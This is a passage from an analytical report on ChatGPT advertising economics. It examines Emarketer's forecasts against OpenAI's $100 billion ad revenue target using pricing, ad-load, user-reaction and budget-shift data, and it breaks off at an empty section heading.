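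The 90% figure is about right if the comparison is with the $50 billion in Elliott's LinkedIn post. The $5.41 billion is 10.8% of $50 billion, a shortfall of 89.2%, which is consistent with his "1/10th". The 90% almost certainly compares the whole US chatbot market with the revenue that Elliott thinks OpenAI expects from the US, and the better-known worldwide target then replaced the US one.

The weakest number in the calculation is the $50 billion in US advertising revenue that Elliott says OpenAI expected. OpenAI hasn't published that number, and the yearly targets that Axios reported are totals, with no separate figure for the US. Elliott may have seen a breakdown, or he may have assumed that half of the revenue would come from the US. If OpenAI expected $40 billion from the US, the shortfall would be 86%, and if it expected $30 billion, the shortfall would be 82%. OpenAI would still miss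 its target by a wide margin in either case, but the "roughly 90%" figure depends on Elliott's number being right.

The calculation also favors OpenAI in one respect, because it counts the entire US market as ChatGPT's. Microsoft and Amazon sell chatbot ads too, and Emarketer expects Google to start selling them in its Gemini assistant in 2027. The shares below are only illustrations.

| ChatGPT's share of US chatbot ads in 2030 | ChatGPT's US ad revenue | Shortfall against $50 billion | Shortfall against $100 billion |
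|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5.41 billion | 89.2% | 94.6% |
| 80% | $4.33 billion | 91.3% | 95.7% |
| 60% | $3.25 billion | 93.5% | 96.8% |

ChatGPT earns 40% less in the bottom row than in the top one, but the shortfall against $50 billion grows by only about four percentage points. When a forecast is this far below a target, even differences that would matter a great deal to OpenAI barely change the percentage. The stakes are easier to see in dollars. Emarketer expects American advertisers to spend about $5 billion on all chatbots in 2030, while Elliott believes OpenAI is counting on $50 billion from them for ChatGPT alone.

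### What a US forecast says about a worldwide target

A US forecast leaves out everything OpenAI earns in other countries. On the May podcast, when the host compared an older Emarketer forecast with OpenAI's target, Elliott pointed out that the forecast was for the US and the target was global.

The forecast still has some bearing on the target. If Emarketer is right about the US and ChatGPT takes the whole market there, OpenAI would need another $94.6 billion from the rest of the world, more than 17 times its US ad revenue. How plausible this is depends on the share of ChatGPT's ad revenue that comes from Americans.

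| US share of ChatGPT's ad revenue in 2030 | Worldwide revenue if the US brings in $5.41 billion | Shortfall against $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10.8 billion | 89% |
| 33% | $16.4 billion | 84% |
| 25% | $21.6 billion | 78% |
| 10% | $54.1 billion | 46% |

The top row uses the split in Elliott's post, so it gives the same shortfall as before. If the US accounts for half of the target and half of the actual revenue, an 89% shortfall there means an 89% shortfall overall. This is probably the best defense of Emarketer's July sentence, but it requires a forecast for other countries, which Emarketer didn't make.

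The bottom row is close to an upper limit. Slightly more than a tenth of ChatGPT's weekly users live in the US and Canada, so a US share of 10% would mean that advertisers pay about as much to reach a user in India or Brazil as one in Ohio. Advertisers pay less for users in India or Brazil on other platforms, and there is no obvious reason to expect ChatGPT to differ. Even with a 10% US share, OpenAI would earn little more than half of its target.

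Emarketer's forecast covers only the US, so it doesn't show how far OpenAI will fall short worldwide. But if its figure of $5.41 billion is right, OpenAI can't reach its target unless users abroad somehow become worth more to advertisers than Americans are. This conclusion doesn't depend on the $50 billion figure.

OpenAI's target requires far more revenue per American user than Emarketer forecasts. If about a tenth of the 2.75 billion weekly users OpenAI hopes to have were in the US and Canada, there would be about 275 million of them. Elliott's $50 billion would then require about $180 a year from each, and the other $50 billion would require about $20 from each user elsewhere. Emarketer's $5.41 billion also comes to about $20 per user in the US and Canada, even if ChatGPT gets all of it. The US figures are slightly too low because the user count includes Canadians.

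The 2026 figures have the same mismatch, since Emarketer's $0.96 billion is for the US and OpenAI's $2.5 billion is worldwide. The effect is smaller because ads started in the US and reached most other countries late in the year. If ChatGPT earned the whole $0.96 billion and nothing abroad, it would miss its 2026 target by 62%. Revenue from other countries would reduce that shortfall, but it would grow if some of the $0.96 billion went to rival chatbots.

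### Which chatbots the $5.41 billion covers

The July coverage differs on which products Emarketer's chatbot category includes. Goodwin's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads could miss $100 billion revenue target* lists ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google AI Mode and Amazon's Alexa for Shopping (formerly Rufus). Fast Company Middle East lists the same four. PPC Land puts AI Mode under conversational search and lists ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini as the chatbots.

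PPC Land is right that Emarketer counts AI Mode as conversational search rather than as a chatbot. Emarketer's page for the forecast and its definitions both use AI Mode as an example of conversational search and contrast it with standalone chatbots. The dollar figures also support this reading. Emarketer forecasts that conversational search will bring in about $4.65 billion in 2026, nearly five times the chatbot total. If AI Mode were counted as a chatbot, almost all of that $4.65 billion would have to come from Bing, which is hard to believe.

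However, Goodwin and Fast Company Middle East are right about Amazon. Emarketer names Rufus in its definition of chatbot ads, and its *ChatGPT's ad inventory expands, attracts big brands despite basic ad tools* lists Alexa+ alongside ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. Emarketer counts Microsoft's Copilot assistant as a chatbot but the similarly named Bing Copilot Search as conversational search.

Emarketer expects conversational search ads to grow faster than chatbot ads, and its doubts are about assistants that aren't attached to a search engine. A reader who mistakenly thinks the $5.41 billion includes AI Mode will conclude that Emarketer is more pessimistic than it is, and that it expects people to ignore ads in AI conversations of every kind.

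Spending could also shift between the two categories, because Google owns both AI Mode, which counts as search, and Gemini, which counts as a chatbot, and could steer users and advertisers from one to the other. Alongside its main forecast, Emarketer describes a "high chatbot cannibalization scenario", in which chatbot ads such as those in Gemini take a significant part of the spending that would otherwise go to AI Mode and to ads around AI Overviews. Chatbot advertising would then be larger than in the main forecast, but OpenAI would not necessarily gain, since in Emarketer's example the money moves from some Google products to another.

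Even a very large shift would not easily produce $50 billion for ChatGPT. That is 73% of the $68.25 billion Emarketer expects US advertisers to spend on AI advertising in 2030, which includes all the search ads next to Google's summaries. For OpenAI to earn that much, the total would have to be much bigger, or ChatGPT would have to attract money from outside AI advertising, such as ordinary search and social media budgets.

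Emarketer's $5.41 billion is a forecast of what advertisers will actually spend, so it's misleading to call it a ceiling, as Adweek and Goodwin do, or an addressable market, as Elliott does. Those terms suggest a fixed pool of money that limits what OpenAI can earn however well it does. But ChatGPT is probably the largest seller in the market, so the size of the market depends in large part on ChatGPT's success. If its ads worked very well, advertisers would spend more on them and the market would be bigger. The market forecast is therefore close to being the same as a forecast for ChatGPT, and can't serve as independent evidence for one.

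### How the claim changed in the retelling

Adweek's headline described OpenAI as "on pace to miss" its own forecast, a phrase people usually use about a running total. Emarketer had made a separate forecast for a year that was still more than three years away, rather than measuring OpenAI's progress and projecting it forward. Several outlets went on to treat that forecast as if it were an actual result.

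TechSpot made the most serious mistake when it originally reported that OpenAI's ad revenue could fall 90% short of its 2026 target. That would mean revenue of $250 million, about a quarter of what Emarketer expected US chatbots to earn that year, and nothing in the forecast supports it. TechSpot also wrote that the research "allegedly confirms" that OpenAI's targets had been well above its actual results, although Emarketer was comparing two sets of expectations. It also described the $5.41 billion as the global revenue potential of the whole AI industry, although that figure excludes other countries and AI ads on search engines. TechSpot later changed its text.

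Futurism ran its story a day earlier, on July 20, under a present-tense headline, *OpenAI Appears to Be Missing Its Sales Goals by a Vast Margin*. Wilkins (2026) writes that OpenAI is "currently struggling to reach just $1 billion", but Emarketer's figure of just under $1 billion was a full-year forecast for several companies combined, as he explains two paragraphs later. He also calls the 2026 market a "six-figure stream", when it has nine figures. The page's summary is more accurate than its headline, since it says that OpenAI is on track to undershoot a five-year projection.

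Localogy's *Did OpenAI Overestimate its Ad Revenue Potential?* (2026) has a calmer tone but makes a similar error. It lists the steps OpenAI had taken to make ads easier to buy and concludes that these steps hadn't brought in money as fast as the company first anticipated. But a forecast for 2030 can't show whether OpenAI was behind schedule in July.

Reports also made the conditions for OpenAI's success harsher as the story spread. In Goodwin's summary of Adweek, OpenAI's target assumes that it will capture search budgets at scale, dominate a mature chatbot market and outperform every ad format in history. Wilkins calls these "three miracles" and writes of advertisers putting all their budgets into chatbots. TechSpot says OpenAI's revenue could skyrocket if advertisers completely abandoned search engines, social media and other traditional channels. The $100 billion target is extraordinary,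 but reaching it wouldn't require advertisers to abandon every other channel. It is about a fifth of the roughly $491 billion that Google and Meta earned from ads in 2025.

Emarketer deserves some of the blame. In its July article, it made clear that its own figure was for the US but compared it with a worldwide target. In the later article that lists Alexa+ and Gemini, it compared OpenAI's $2.5 billion and $100 billion figures with the chatbot market "as a whole", without saying in that passage that it meant the US market. A journalist who read only that passage would reasonably conclude that Emarketer had made a global forecast.

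### Whether Emarketer has revised its forecast

Emarketer has changed its AI advertising forecasts before, and the change is easy to misread as a cut of almost four fifths. In June 2025, Reuters' *AI-driven search ad spending set to surge to $26 billion by 2029* (2025) reported that Emarketer expected US spending on AI search ads to rise from just over $1 billion that year to nearly $26 billion in 2029. The podcast host read out similar figures in May 2026: $2 billion in 2026, $5 billion in 2027, $13 billion in 2028 and $25 billion in 2029. A month later, Emarketer was forecasting $5.41 billion for chatbots in 2030.

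But the new forecast has three categories where the older one had one. Emarketer's *AI Search Ad Spending* (2026), from January, forecast spending on AI search in general, using a definition that starts with ads inside platforms such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity. In June, Emarketer separated chatbots from conversational search and counted search-adjacent ads on a much larger scale. The new 2026 figures for chatbots and conversational search total about $5.6 billion, well above the $2 billion in the older forecast. Because the older forecast had no separate line for chatbots, the totals can't show whether Emarketer became more pessimistic about ChatGPT when it split the category, though it may well have.

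Emarketer appears not to have changed its ad forecast since June. The article that mentions Alexa+ and Gemini, from about the start of August, reports that ChatGPT was showing more ads and attracting bigger brands, but it repeats both chatbot figures, under $1 billion for 2026 and $5.41 billion for 2030. On August 17, Emarketer's *Highly unlikely predictions* (2026) listed a $100 billion chatbot ad business among the three least likely scenarios in social media, along with a regulatory ban on addictive feeds and a revival of Facebook.

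On October 13, Emarketer published a revised forecast of the number of people who use AI. According to MediaPost's *AI Generational Shift Gives Media Buyers New Demographics* (2026), the firm expects women and older people to drive growth and still expects Google to overtake OpenAI in 2027. This doesn't contradict Elliott's argument about where people will use AI. The revision did not update the $5.41 billion figure, which dates from the spring, when OpenAI had yet to open most of its 89 markets and Emarketer had only a few months of ChatGPT ads to study.

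## How many ads ChatGPT can show and what they will sell for

An ad business earns the number of ads it shows multiplied by the price of each one. Because advertisers quote prices per thousand impressions, the formula is:

revenue = impressions × CPM ÷ 1,000

Emarketer expects ChatGPT's CPM to fall to about $15 by 2030. At that price, the $5.41 billion Emarketer forecasts for US chatbots requires about 360 billion impressions a year, and OpenAI's worldwide target of $100 billion requires about 6.7 trillion. If OpenAI reaches its goal of 2.75 billion weekly users, each would have to see 6.6 ads a day to meet that target, or 1.7 at the launch price of $60.

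OpenAI keeps its more expensive plans ad-free, though, so many of those users will not see ads. People on the Free and Go plans have to see more ads to make up for them. The Barclays table has 1.7 billion eligible users in 2030.

| CPM | Impressions a year for $100 billion | Ads a day per weekly user | Ads a day per eligible user |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 6.7 trillion | 6.6 | 10.7 |
| $25 | 4.0 trillion | 4.0 | 6.4 |
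| $40 | 2.5 trillion | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| $60 | 1.7 trillion | 1.7 | 2.7 |

The last column matters most because ChatGPT's format limits how many ads a person can see. OpenAI shows one ad unit below a response, and Barclays assumes that people send four messages a day. An eligible user can therefore see about four ads a day, but OpenAI would need to show 10.7 at Emarketer's price.

On these assumptions, OpenAI would need an average CPM of at least about $40 to reach $100 billion, even with an ad under every answer. The real minimum is higher because OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about health and politics. The $40 figure is also a worldwide average, and most of ChatGPT's users live in countries where advertisers usually pay less.

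OpenAI could show more ads by putting several under an answer or by getting people to send more messages. The ads it is testing during image generation are a small step toward showing more. But with the current format and the usage Barclays assumes, OpenAI can't reach $100 billion in ad revenue at a price of $15.

### Why the price fell from $60

In mid-April, nine weeks after the launch, Digiday's *‘Everything is coming down’* reported that the CPM had fallen from $60 to as low as $25. Buyers were paying different prices. Jai Amin of the agency Jellyfish said the base rate was still $60 but averages were closer to $45. An unnamed ad executive who bought through Criteo was seeing $25 to $35, and Ad Age had reported prices as low as $15.

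The drop from $60 to $25 therefore compares a list price with roughly the lowest price some buyers were getting. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*, overstates the drop by treating it as a collapse in ChatGPT ad prices generally. In late August, AdExchanger's *How ChatGPT Justifies Its CPMs; Is “Chatbot Ads” Its Own Specialty?* (2026) still put CPMs at around $60 and said advertisers were pushing back. Prices may have recovered over the summer, but it seems more likely that OpenAI kept a high list price and many buyers paid less, as Amin had described.

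Weak demand could explain the discounts. When Digiday reported them, ChatGPT had no live auction in which low bids could have pushed the price down. OpenAI and its partners must have agreed to accept less, which sellers don't usually do when they have plenty of customers at full price. Robert Webster, who founded the AI marketing consultancy TAU, said advertisers were taking OpenAI's word for what an impression was worth because nobody independent could check. According to AdExchanger, early buyers also get some credit, and perhaps some press coverage, for being first. The part of the price that reflects this benefit will disappear as ads in ChatGPT become ordinary.

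The other explanation is that this happens when a new ad seller opens up to more advertisers. OpenAI had cut its minimum commitment, which let in advertisers with less to spend. Ashley Fletcher of Adthena, a search intelligence company with clients in the pilot, thought OpenAI was preparing for a wider auction and a global rollout. Similarly, Netflix launched its ad tier in 2022 at a CPM of about $55 to $65, which fell to $20 to $30 within a year.

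The price probably fell both because ad slots multiplied faster than demand and because OpenAI set it too high to begin with. More buyers alone wouldn't lower it, since an extra bidder for the same number of slots either raises the price or leaves it unchanged. The Keyword (2026) cites data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower showing that impressions rose about 600% between early and mid-March.

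Advertisers were also having trouble spending the money they had committed. Digiday's *ChatGPT ad delivery struggles are testing advertiser patience* compares OpenAI's problem with the one Netflix had, which was high demand and too little inventory. So advertisers seem to have wanted to try ChatGPT, but few wanted to keep paying $60.

The second explanation fits the evidence better, but it doesn't help OpenAI's case much. If prices fall whenever a platform adds inventory, OpenAI's could fall a long way, because its plan requires several trillion impressions. Netflix's ad price roughly halved with far fewer impressions.

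Emarketer's $15 isn't especially low by industry standards. Digiday gives average CPMs from the agency Gupta Media of $3.02 for TikTok, $4.82 for Facebook, $7.63 for Instagram and $10.33 for Google's display ads. At $15, ChatGPT ads would cost about twice as much as Instagram's. LinkedIn, at $39.19, is the best precedent for a lasting high price, which advertisers accept because they value reaching people in a professional setting. The $40 minimum is about the same as LinkedIn's price, but OpenAI would have to get it for an ad under every answer it gives to 1.7 billion people.

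### What changes when advertisers pay for clicks

The CPM is also becoming a less useful guide to what OpenAI earns, because advertisers in most campaigns now pay by the click or aim for an outcome such as a sale. In May, OpenAI was already describing CPM buying as a "preliminary means to understand demand".

*OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* (The Next Web, 2026) put the first bids at $3 to $5 per click. By September the range was $3 to $22, and OpenAI had published no benchmarks to explain the wide spread, according to *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). Some advertisers pay less. *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the largest account with public figures paid $1.72 per click.

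Click rates are low. *ChatGPT Ad CTR Topped 1% In 4 Markets, Not In The U.S* (Southern, 2026) cites Similarweb panel data in which more than 1% of impressions led to a click in four countries, but not in the United States. The table converts the prices above into effective CPMs, using 0.5% to illustrate a lower click rate.

| Price per click | Effective CPM if 0.5% click | Effective CPM if 1% click |
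|---|---|---|
| $1.72 | $8.60 | $17.20 |
| $3 | $15 | $30 |
| $5 | $25 | $50 |
| $22 | $110 | $220 |

Emarketer's price of $15 per thousand views is equivalent to $3 per click if one viewer in 200 clicks. That is within the range of what advertisers pay today, so Elliott's price forecast doesn't require a large change. OpenAI's $40 minimum is harder to reach because it requires $4 per click and a 1% click rate on average across all answers, including those about homework and broken code.

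Paying by the click moves risk from the advertiser to OpenAI. Under CPM pricing, OpenAI earns about the same from an ad that everybody ignores as from one that sends buyers to a shop, but under CPC pricing it earns nothing from the ignored ad. Showing more ads therefore makes up for a low price only if people click on the extra ads. Better matching now raises revenue without any increase in ad load.

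Pricing per action shifts more risk to OpenAI. If a shop pays only for sales, OpenAI also bears the risk that the shop's website is slow or its prices are too high. For now, the shop probably keeps that risk in most outcome-based buying, because OpenAI can still bill those campaigns by the click.

A shop that takes that risk will eventually compare what it pays for a click with what the click earns. Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, whose October working paper Rijo describes, estimate that a click from ChatGPT is worth about $0.26 to an online shop that wants the same return it gets from Google's search ads. At a 1% click rate, that is a CPM of $2.60. If they are right and the ads don't improve, even a $15 CPM is too high for online shops, though a bank or a software company can earn far more from a single customer.

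### How often ads appear now

Several firms tried to measure ChatGPT's ad load in the spring and summer. Their results range from 13% to 77%, but the firms were mostly measuring different things.

The lowest figure comes from Evertune, which sells marketing software for AI platforms. *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Evertune ran more than 401,000 prompts in 12 categories between May 21 and June 8, and that about 13% of the responses had an ad below them. The rate was 6.7% for prompts about games and 17.8% for home and garden. Evertune normally tracks brands, so its prompts probably include fewer tasks such as rewriting an email than real conversations do, and the true average at the time may have been lower.

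SE Ranking, which makes search marketing software, tested 50,000 prompts in 20 categories over the summer and found ads on 26% of commercial prompts, Adegbola reports in Search Engine Land. According to Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*, Google shows ads about as often in AI Mode, its own chat product. But an ordinary page of Google results can hold several ads at once, and Elliott argues that chatbots can't carry ads as densely as search engines.

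The highest figure, 77% of responses with an ad, comes from the marketing agency Seer Interactive. Its *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* (2026) covers the prompts that the agency tracks for its clients in 97 separate workspaces, where the share rose from 38% to 77% over about two weeks in July. These numbers are shaky, because Seer first gave the starting share as 7.1% before correcting it to 38%, and it describes the rise as 34 percentage points when the difference is 39. The prompts are also ones that companies care about enough to monitor, and business software alone accounted for more than a fifth of the ads. The 77% therefore suggests that OpenAI can show ads in most answers on subjects where advertisers are keen.

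The three results can't show a trend because the prompts differ, but Sensor Tower has tracked the same measure for several months, so its data can show one. It has a panel of adults who let it record the ads they see, and *More than 1,400 Brands Have Tested ChatGPT Ads Since Launch* (2026) says the ChatGPT data comes from American panel members who use the Android app. EMARKETER reports that these users saw about twice as many ads per hour in July as in April. PPC Land reports that by August the increase since April was 163%, or about 26% a month.

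Sensor Tower warns that its estimates may not be accurate for any particular app, and treats them as a guide to the direction of change. Ads per hour can also rise without an increase in ad load if people see the same number of ads but spend less time in the app. A decline in use as large as the one in the spring would raise ads per hour by roughly a fifth, so it could explain only a small part of the 163%.

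*ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports that figure for American desktop users in September. It isn't directly comparable with Evertune's 6.7% for games in early June, because Evertune counted responses and the September data counts chats, which usually contain several responses. If each response had a 6.7% chance of carrying an ad, a chat with nine responses would have a 46% chance of containing at least one. Ad load has almost certainly risen since June, but the 47% figure doesn't show by how much.

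OpenAI has a lot of room to show more ads. Kaiser and Schulze estimate that ads bring in about $1 a year per free user, while OpenAI's projections for 2030 imply about $40. At a CPM of $15, $1 a year is 67 impressions per user, or a little more than one a week, and $40 is about seven a day.

### Whether Emarketer's figure needs an ad in nearly every commercial response

The numbers above are enough for a rough test of Elliott's claim that even Emarketer's forecast requires an ad in nearly every commercial response.

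If OpenAI meets its user target, about a tenth of its users, 275 million people, are in the US and Canada, and each sends four messages a day, they would get about 400 billion responses a year. At a CPM of $15, Emarketer's forecast of $5.41 billion requires 360 billion impressions, or an ad under 90% of all responses, commercial or not. The share falls to 54% at $25 and 22% at $60.

The share of responses that are commercial is uncertain. In a sample of prompts from Sensor Tower, the consultancy Bain found that shopping made up 9.8% of ChatGPT use in June 2025, up from 7.8% in January. If the share were still about a tenth in 2030, an ad under every shopping response in the US and Canada would bring in roughly $600 million at $15, about a ninth of Emarketer's forecast.

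Elliott's claim holds up and, if anything, is too mild. At his own price, ChatGPT couldn't earn $5.41 billion from shopping conversations alone. Emarketer's forecast therefore requires quite a lot of advertising, even though it seems very pessimistic next to OpenAI's target. Emarketer must be assuming that Americans will use chatbots much more than Barclays does, that other chatbots will contribute a good deal, or that "commercial" covers much more than shopping.

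Elliott offers this as a reason to doubt that chatbots can do well, but OpenAI already seems willing to do what he describes. Seer's 77% is close to an ad in nearly every commercial response, at least in the subjects its clients care about. OpenAI also isn't limiting ads to shopping. PYMNTS's *83% of ChatGPT Ad Triggers Don’t Exist in Traditional Search* (2026) reports Similarweb's finding that 83% of the queries that led to an ad would never have triggered one based on keywords. In Seer Interactive's data, 43% of the ads appeared when people were looking for general information or advice, before they had begun to compare products.

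This may mean that OpenAI has found moments that are valuable to advertisers and that Google can't sell, such as when a user describes a problem before knowing that a product exists to solve it. Or it may mean that OpenAI is putting ads where people aren't thinking of buying anything.

There are signs of the latter. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* found that one ad in seven appeared for the wrong topic. The firm suggests that there may not be enough relevant conversations for all the ads, although it says its data can't confirm this. Seer Interactive scored each ad from 1 to 5 on how well it suited the answer above it. In Seer's first batch of data, the software company Monday.com had 21 ads on prompts related to law firms. Over the next two weeks, the share of ads with no meaningful connection to the answer fell from 22% to 4%, but the share that were properly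 on topic also fell, from 50% to 38%. Seer calls this an improvement, although the average score fell from 3.39 to 3.29. By then, most ads were in roughly the right category but not about what the person had asked.

OpenAI can quickly show ads in more conversations, but the conversations it adds are likely to be worth less than the ones it filled first. Ads in them will get fewer clicks, so OpenAI will earn less per impression from advertisers who pay by the click.

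The table shows what different combinations would earn worldwide in 2030, using Barclays' 1.7 billion eligible users and four messages a day.

| Share of all responses with an ad | Revenue at a $15 CPM | Revenue at a $60 CPM | CPM needed for $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | $5 billion | $19 billion | $310 |
| 26% | $10 billion | $39 billion | $155 |
| 50% | $19 billion | $74 billion | $81 |
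| 77% | $29 billion | $115 billion | $52 |
| 100% | $37 billion | $149 billion | $40 |

To reach its $100 billion target, OpenAI would need an ad load across all prompts similar to the one Seer measured on its clients' prompts, and it would need to sell those ads at close to the launch price. Achieving only the ad load or only the price would still produce a large business. Ads under half of all responses would bring in $19 billion at $15, and ads under a quarter of them would bring in almost $40 billion at $60. Both figures are far below the target, but far above the worldwide revenue that Emarketer's US forecast would imply if Americans supplied half of it.

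More messages would help in every row, but each one adds computing costs. Kaiser and Schulze put the computing cost of answering a free user's questions at about $5 a year. At 1,460 messages a year, that is about a third of a cent per message, so at a CPM of $15 OpenAI would need to show an ad under roughly 23% of answers to cover the computing cost.

### How users have reacted

The only limit within OpenAI's control is how many ads people will put up with. The company has been reassuring about this from the beginning. At the end of August, it wrote that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience "have remained strong" throughout the global rollout, but it didn't publish the measures. OpenAI was raising ad load quickly at the time, so it presumably believed them, but outsiders can't tell whether trust was unchanged or had fallen by an amount OpenAI found acceptable.

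Public comment on the ads became friendlier. Digiday reports that the analytics company Pulsar's sentiment score rose from -17.9% at launch to 49.3% in mid-April. This is weak evidence about users, because Pulsar said some of the strongest positive voices were in marketing and business, and people who work in advertising had a reason to welcome a new place to advertise. The score at launch also reflected other news, including a deal between OpenAI and the Pentagon.

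Apptopia's finding that daily time per user fell by almost a fifth in the spring is more worrying. Digiday doesn't blame the ads, and the timing supports that caution. Use held fairly steady in the first weeks of the pilot, and until mid-April ads ran only in the United States, where ad load was low. If Apptopia's figures are worldwide, most of the users they cover had never seen an ad in ChatGPT.

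Kaiser and Schulze have much better evidence, because they could compare countries with and without ads. They followed visits to 1,898 online shops over 60 weeks, ending on August 22. OpenAI introduced ads in one group of countries after another but didn't reach the European Union until two days after the data ended, so the EU could serve as a control group. For each shop, country and type of device, they compared visits from unpaid links in ChatGPT with visits from unpaid Google results in the same week, so that the effects of a holiday or sale, which would affect both, would cancel out.

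Rijo reports that unpaid visits from ChatGPT to shops fell by an estimated 6% to 8% after ads arrived. The people who still came were as likely to buy as before. The drop suggests that ads reduce use of ChatGPT, but visits to shops are only a proxy for use. Some people may have asked ChatGPT fewer questions about products. Others may have asked just as many but clicked on an ad instead of a link in the answer, in which case OpenAI gained a paid click without losing any use.

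Even if the whole drop came from people using ChatGPT less, raising the ad load would be worthwhile in the short run. If OpenAI doubled its ad load and use fell by 7%, it would show 86% more ads. The study doesn't show what happens at the ad loads that the 2030 target requires, because no country had close to an ad under every response during those 60 weeks.

Research on consumer attitudes suggests that the format of ads matters as much as their number. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) finds that consumers prefer an ad-supported assistant as a compromise between a free one and a subscription, but engage less when ads intrude by taking up space or interrupting. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports that people on its panel dislike ads that make it hard to tell help from promotion. A card below the answer avoids most of these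 problems. Kaiser and Schulze think the obvious way to make the ads more effective is to move them into the answers, where they would also do the most damage to trust.

Users who tire of ads can upgrade to a paid plan, opt out or switch to a rival, and OpenAI benefits if they upgrade. The Keyword argues that because paying subscribers see no ads, advertisers are reaching OpenAI's least committed users. That is a drawback for advertisers, but a subscriber on a $20-a-month plan pays OpenAI $240 a year, about six times the $40 per free user that Kaiser and Schulze derive from its projections for 2030. OpenAI earns nothing from free users who opt out of ads in exchange for fewer daily messages, or from those who switch to a rival. In June, Stan notes, Anthropic and Google were both keeping their chatbots free of ads.

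## Whether advertisers will move money from search to chatbots

OpenAI can add ad space much faster than advertisers can find money to buy it. Companies usually set their advertising budgets in advance, so one that starts buying ads in ChatGPT has to spend less elsewhere or give ChatGPT an increase that would otherwise have gone to Google or Meta. Elliott doubts that many search advertisers will do either. OpenAI can point to the more than 100,000 advertisers that have already run campaigns, though a campaign can cost very little.

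### Where $100 billion would come from

Most of the money OpenAI hopes to win currently goes to search engines, social networks and shopping sites. The ad revenue of the best-known company in each group shows roughly how much money that is.

| What advertisers buy | Seller | Annual ad revenue | $100 billion as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search ads | Google Search | about $224 billion (2025) | 45% |
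| Social media ads | Meta | $196 billion (2025) | 51% |
| Ads on shopping sites | Amazon | about $56 billion (2024) | 178% |

OpenAI wants to build a business half the size of Meta's in under five years. Meta took 17 years, until 2021, to pass $100 billion in ad revenue, as AdExchanger notes.

Advertisers wouldn't necessarily have to cut their current spending for OpenAI to reach its target. If the combined ad revenue of Google and Meta, $491 billion in 2025, grew by 10% a year, it would be about $300 billion higher in 2030, and OpenAI would need a third of that growth. If their revenue grew by only 5% a year, OpenAI would need almost three quarters of the growth. Either way, advertisers would have to spend a great deal on ChatGPT that they would otherwise have spent with its rivals.

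The first money spent on ChatGPT ads probably came from outside search budgets. When OpenAI opened Ads Manager in May, Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S* described ChatGPT advertising as a "test-and-learn exercise" and said advertisers were still working out which budget to use. Many companies keep a small budget for experiments and require little proof before spending it. Search budgets are far larger, but the people who manage them expect ads to produce sales.

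Advertisers should compare the return on the last dollar they spend on search and on chatbots, not the average return. Suppose a shop gets $4 in sales for every dollar it spends on Google, but only $2 for each of the last thousand dollars, because it has already bought ads on the most useful searches. It should move that $1,000 to ChatGPT if the ads there bring in more than $2 per dollar, even if they do worse than Google's on average. A small shift is therefore easy to justify, but a large one is much harder because the shop would have to give up more valuable searches to reach less promising conversations.

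OpenAI also wants money that small businesses spend on social media. According to The Information, OpenAI executives told ad technology firms that one priority was small local businesses such as car washes and dry cleaners, which puts the company in direct competition with Meta.

### Why Emarketer expects the money to stay with Google

Bain estimates that shopping made up about a tenth of ChatGPT use in mid-2025, which supports Elliott's view that people using a search engine are more ready to buy than people using a chatbot. On Barclays' assumptions, users eligible for ads will send about 2.5 trillion messages in 2030. If a tenth of those were about shopping and the rest earned nothing, OpenAI would need about 40 cents from each shopping message to meet its target for that year. That is roughly nine times what Google earned from the average search in 2025, including searches that weren't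 commercial.

A conversation can become commercial after it starts. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, Similarweb data from the spring found that 46% of users who began with no commercial intent showed signs of wanting to buy something by the time an ad appeared. But OpenAI's system selects conversations that suit an ad. Search Engine Land reports that prompts about Mother's Day were about three times as likely as average to trigger one. The 46% figure covers only users who saw an ad, and they were more likely than other users to have mentioned something an advertiser sells. It therefore doesn't show how often a chat about homework turns into shopping.

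Elliott also argues that people who use AI keep searching, and Google's growth so far is consistent with that. Its search revenue rose by about 13% in 2025, from $198 billion to $224 billion, while hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every week. But ChatGPT had no ads then, so this growth can't show what advertisers do when they can buy ads there too.

Google's results won't soon show whether advertisers are moving money from search to chatbots. OpenAI's advertising revenue target of $2.5 billion for 2026 is about 1% of Google's 2025 search revenue, which grew by roughly ten times that amount during the year. Even if all of OpenAI's revenue came out of search budgets, the loss would not be noticeable in Google's accounts. A loss the size of OpenAI's 2028 target, $25 billion, probably would be, since it equals about 11% of Google's 2025 search revenue.

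Emarketer's October forecast that Google will overtake OpenAI in AI users adds only a little to Elliott's argument. MediaPost reports that the firm expects Google to do better with people who are less comfortable with technology. That wouldn't make ChatGPT's users less valuable, and most large advertisers already buy from several companies.

A better reason to expect the money to stay is that Google's advertisers don't have to do anything to extend their campaigns into its AI answers. Google does this automatically for existing Search, Shopping and Performance Max campaigns, as muskan-blog's *ChatGPT ads are live* explains. (Performance Max campaigns automatically place ads across Google's services.) A camping shop that already buys Google ads can therefore reach someone asking AI Mode about tents and measure the results with its existing tools. To reach the same person in ChatGPT, the shop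 has to open another account, write new ads, describe the conversations where it wants them to appear and set up OpenAI's tracking.

The shop also has less information on ChatGPT than on Google. Google shows advertisers many of the searches that triggered their ads, so the shop can stop paying for the useless ones. According to SE Ranking's *How to advertise on ChatGPT*, ChatGPT advertisers can't see the conversations that triggered their ads, so they have to try different hints and see which ones work. OpenAI can't easily fix this because it has promised to keep conversations private.

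In September, OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* connections to the online shop platform Shopify and the marketing software HubSpot, and a way to create ads by typing a few prompts. A shop owner can now try ChatGPT ads with little effort, and many businesses have tried them.

### How many advertisers ChatGPT has

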